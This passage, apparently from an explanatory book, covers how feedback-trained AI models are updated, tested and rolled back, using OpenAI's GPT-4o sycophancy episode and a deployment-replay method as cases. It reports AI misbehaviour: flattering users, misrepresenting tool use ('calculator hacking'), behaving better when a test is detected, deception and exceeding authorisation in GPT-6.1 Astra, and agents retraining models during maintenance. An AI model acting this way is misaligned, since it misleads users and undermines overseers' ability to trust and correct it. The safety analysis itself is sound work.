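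The update combined several changes, some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

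Changing the relative weights of two rewards can change which answer training favours, as it did with the shop's helpfulness and accuracy scores. The added thumbs signal could therefore have encouraged flattery even if the primary reward still favoured candour. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights it used.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, fixed tests of things like mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

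The company released the update despite the testers' unease because the signals from users were positive. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well on both the reward and the test. Meta's live test of its heart reward had the same weakness. A larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely, not sycophancy.

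The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage for the next two days, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called its explanation of the causes an "early assessment". In its first statement, earlier that week, it had said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time to see whether the flattery disappeared. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, and the experiments on users' approval make it more plausible, but OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the flattery it caused.

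OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a release over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a version before release. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using their feedback.

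### What a rollback has to restore

OpenAI's two-step response is a sensible pattern. The company first rewrote the system prompt, which took effect quickly but left the faulty weights in use. It then restored the old weights, which took longer because it wanted to avoid causing new problems across its systems.

To undo an update, the shop needs to restore whatever changed with it, not only the weights. It therefore needs to save each checkpoint together with its gate threshold, system prompt, reward model and document store. The shop calibrated the threshold for one checkpoint, so if it restored March's weights but kept May's threshold, the gate could show many answers that it ought to withhold. If the document store contains a newer and correct returns policy, however, the shop would want to keep that policy.

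The shop should also set aside the logged customer ratings of the faulty version's answers. Those ratings may reward the behaviour that the shop is trying to remove, so using them in the next round of training could bring the fault back.

A fault that goes unnoticed for long is much harder to undo, because every later version may inherit it. The shop would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared and retrain it on the later data, leaving out the part that caused the fault. It can do this only if it has kept old checkpoints and recorded which data went into each one.

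A rollback doesn't help customers who have already acted on a bad answer. If the faulty version wrongly gave 300 people sixty days to return their headphones, the shop has to find those conversations and write to the customers. The shop could at least learn how long a rollback takes by rehearsing one on an ordinary day.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Silent running takes time because the shop has to wait for live requests. Replaying stored conversations avoids the wait. OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation, which it introduced in June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

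1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, along with everything that came before each message.
2. Discard the current model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed grading prompt, and use its frequency as a forecast.
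5. If the model is released, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Because of the fifth step, the developer can find out how wrong it was, which a score on an ordinary test doesn't reveal.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They took data only from users who allowed OpenAI to use it to improve models, and removed identifying details first. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and lying about using a tool.

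OpenAI reports that the method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right. With only 13 cases, the method's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 64% to almost 100%. Across all the categories the researchers tracked, the method was right 84% of the time.

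The forecasts of exact rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Forecasts this close are useful for judging whether a problem is likely to affect hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands.

However, for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. Its forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably stress the large changes, since these matter most for a release decision. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't rely on the method only where it works well. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also weren't strictly made in advance. The researchers updated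 the forecasting system after the model's release, although they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method did better at discovering the behaviour. An automated search of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, but the researchers ran that search only afterwards.

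Replay makes rare faults much easier to find, because a bigger sample takes more computation but doesn't expose more users to them. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A million replays would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in ten million messages. For such faults, developers still need adversarial tests designed to provoke them.

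Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, and a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional test sets, the figure was at least 98.9%.

Models that use tools are difficult to replay safely, because an unreleased coding agent with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services. They then showed a model one real and one simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session in 11.6% of cases without these aids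 and in 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The shop could use the same approach for an assistant that issues refunds.

The shop could replay its own logs, with their owners' permission. At 10,000 conversations a day, a month of logs would contain 300,000 conversations, and the shop should expect about 30 examples of a fault that occurs once in 10,000. It should favour recent conversations, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts may explain some of this variation.

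For a model that learns from its users, the main weakness of replay is that the users' messages don't change in response to the new version. A replay can show that the new version flatters people, but not that people then confide in it more or that those who dislike flattery leave. Replay could probably have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which was common and visible in single replies, but only if someone had first written a grader for it or the search for new misbehaviour had found it.

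Outside auditors seldom have a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried replaying 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, better than chance but too unreliable to decide a release.

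### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company saw high levels of deception and that the model was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

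Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done, as quoted in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. An average of all its test scores might have hidden the problem, as average satisfaction did with GPT-4o.

The reports describe a new model and don't connect its faults to training on live feedback. The decision is still relevant to OpenAI's 2025 promises because it shows a behaviour problem blocking a release. There are other signs that the company changed its process. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included results for sycophancy. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before the company's own staff can use it. These documents don't address each of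 the 2025 promises, so it is harder to tell how often volunteers try new versions early, or how much weight OpenAI now gives a tester's unease when the A/B result is good.

OpenAI set the standard for GPT-6.1, ran the tests and made the release decision. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for stopping the release but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The GPT-4o case partly supports this argument, since OpenAI overruled a warning from its own testers.

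### Who may start an update

Release checks protect users only if nobody can bypass them. An attacker who can replace a checkpoint doesn't need to cast false votes, and an employee in a hurry might skip a test. Software can also bypass the checks. In 2026 the security company Irregular found that AI agents can retrain models during maintenance work, which is a reason to restrict the people and software that can start an update.

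For Astra and similar models, OpenAI reports encrypting checkpoints, isolating its internal systems more strictly and monitoring everything the models do, including their written reasoning. The shop can manage with simpler rules. The account that collects feedback shouldn't be able to start training, and the program that trains a checkpoint shouldn't be able to release it. A release could require approval from two people, one of whom didn't work on the update. For each release, the system should record the data, the test results and who approved it. Restoring the last approved version should be easier than releasing a new one, so any employee on duty should be able to do it without a second person's approval.

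### Rules for systems that learn after sale

The law also limits how some systems may change. Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale or into use, its provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. The provider must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The same article calls for protection against data poisoning.

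Under the Act, "high-risk" covers a list of uses, including screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and marking students' work. It also covers AI in certain products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. A shop's AI assistant that answers questions about returns would not normally be high-risk, but a system that used the same model to screen the shop's job applicants would be.

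A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system has to repeat its conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Repeating it for every new checkpoint would make continual learning impractical, so Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change isn't a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

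The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. When a manufacturer applies for permission to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

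Suppose a company sells a program that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow the company to release a version retrained on images from new scanners if that version still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a separate test set. Using the program to look for tumours would be a new purpose and need a new application. These plans are optional and apply only to medical devices.

Both arrangements could allow frequent updates, because one plan can cover a series of them. But the maker has to specify in advance what may change, which is hard when the training signal is whatever users reward. A plan to "improve helpfulness using customer ratings" would not have shown that GPT-4o would start to encourage impulsive decisions. Neither the EU's rules for high-risk systems nor the FDA's plans cover the personality of a general-purpose chatbot, so neither would have required OpenAI to test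 that update for sycophancy.
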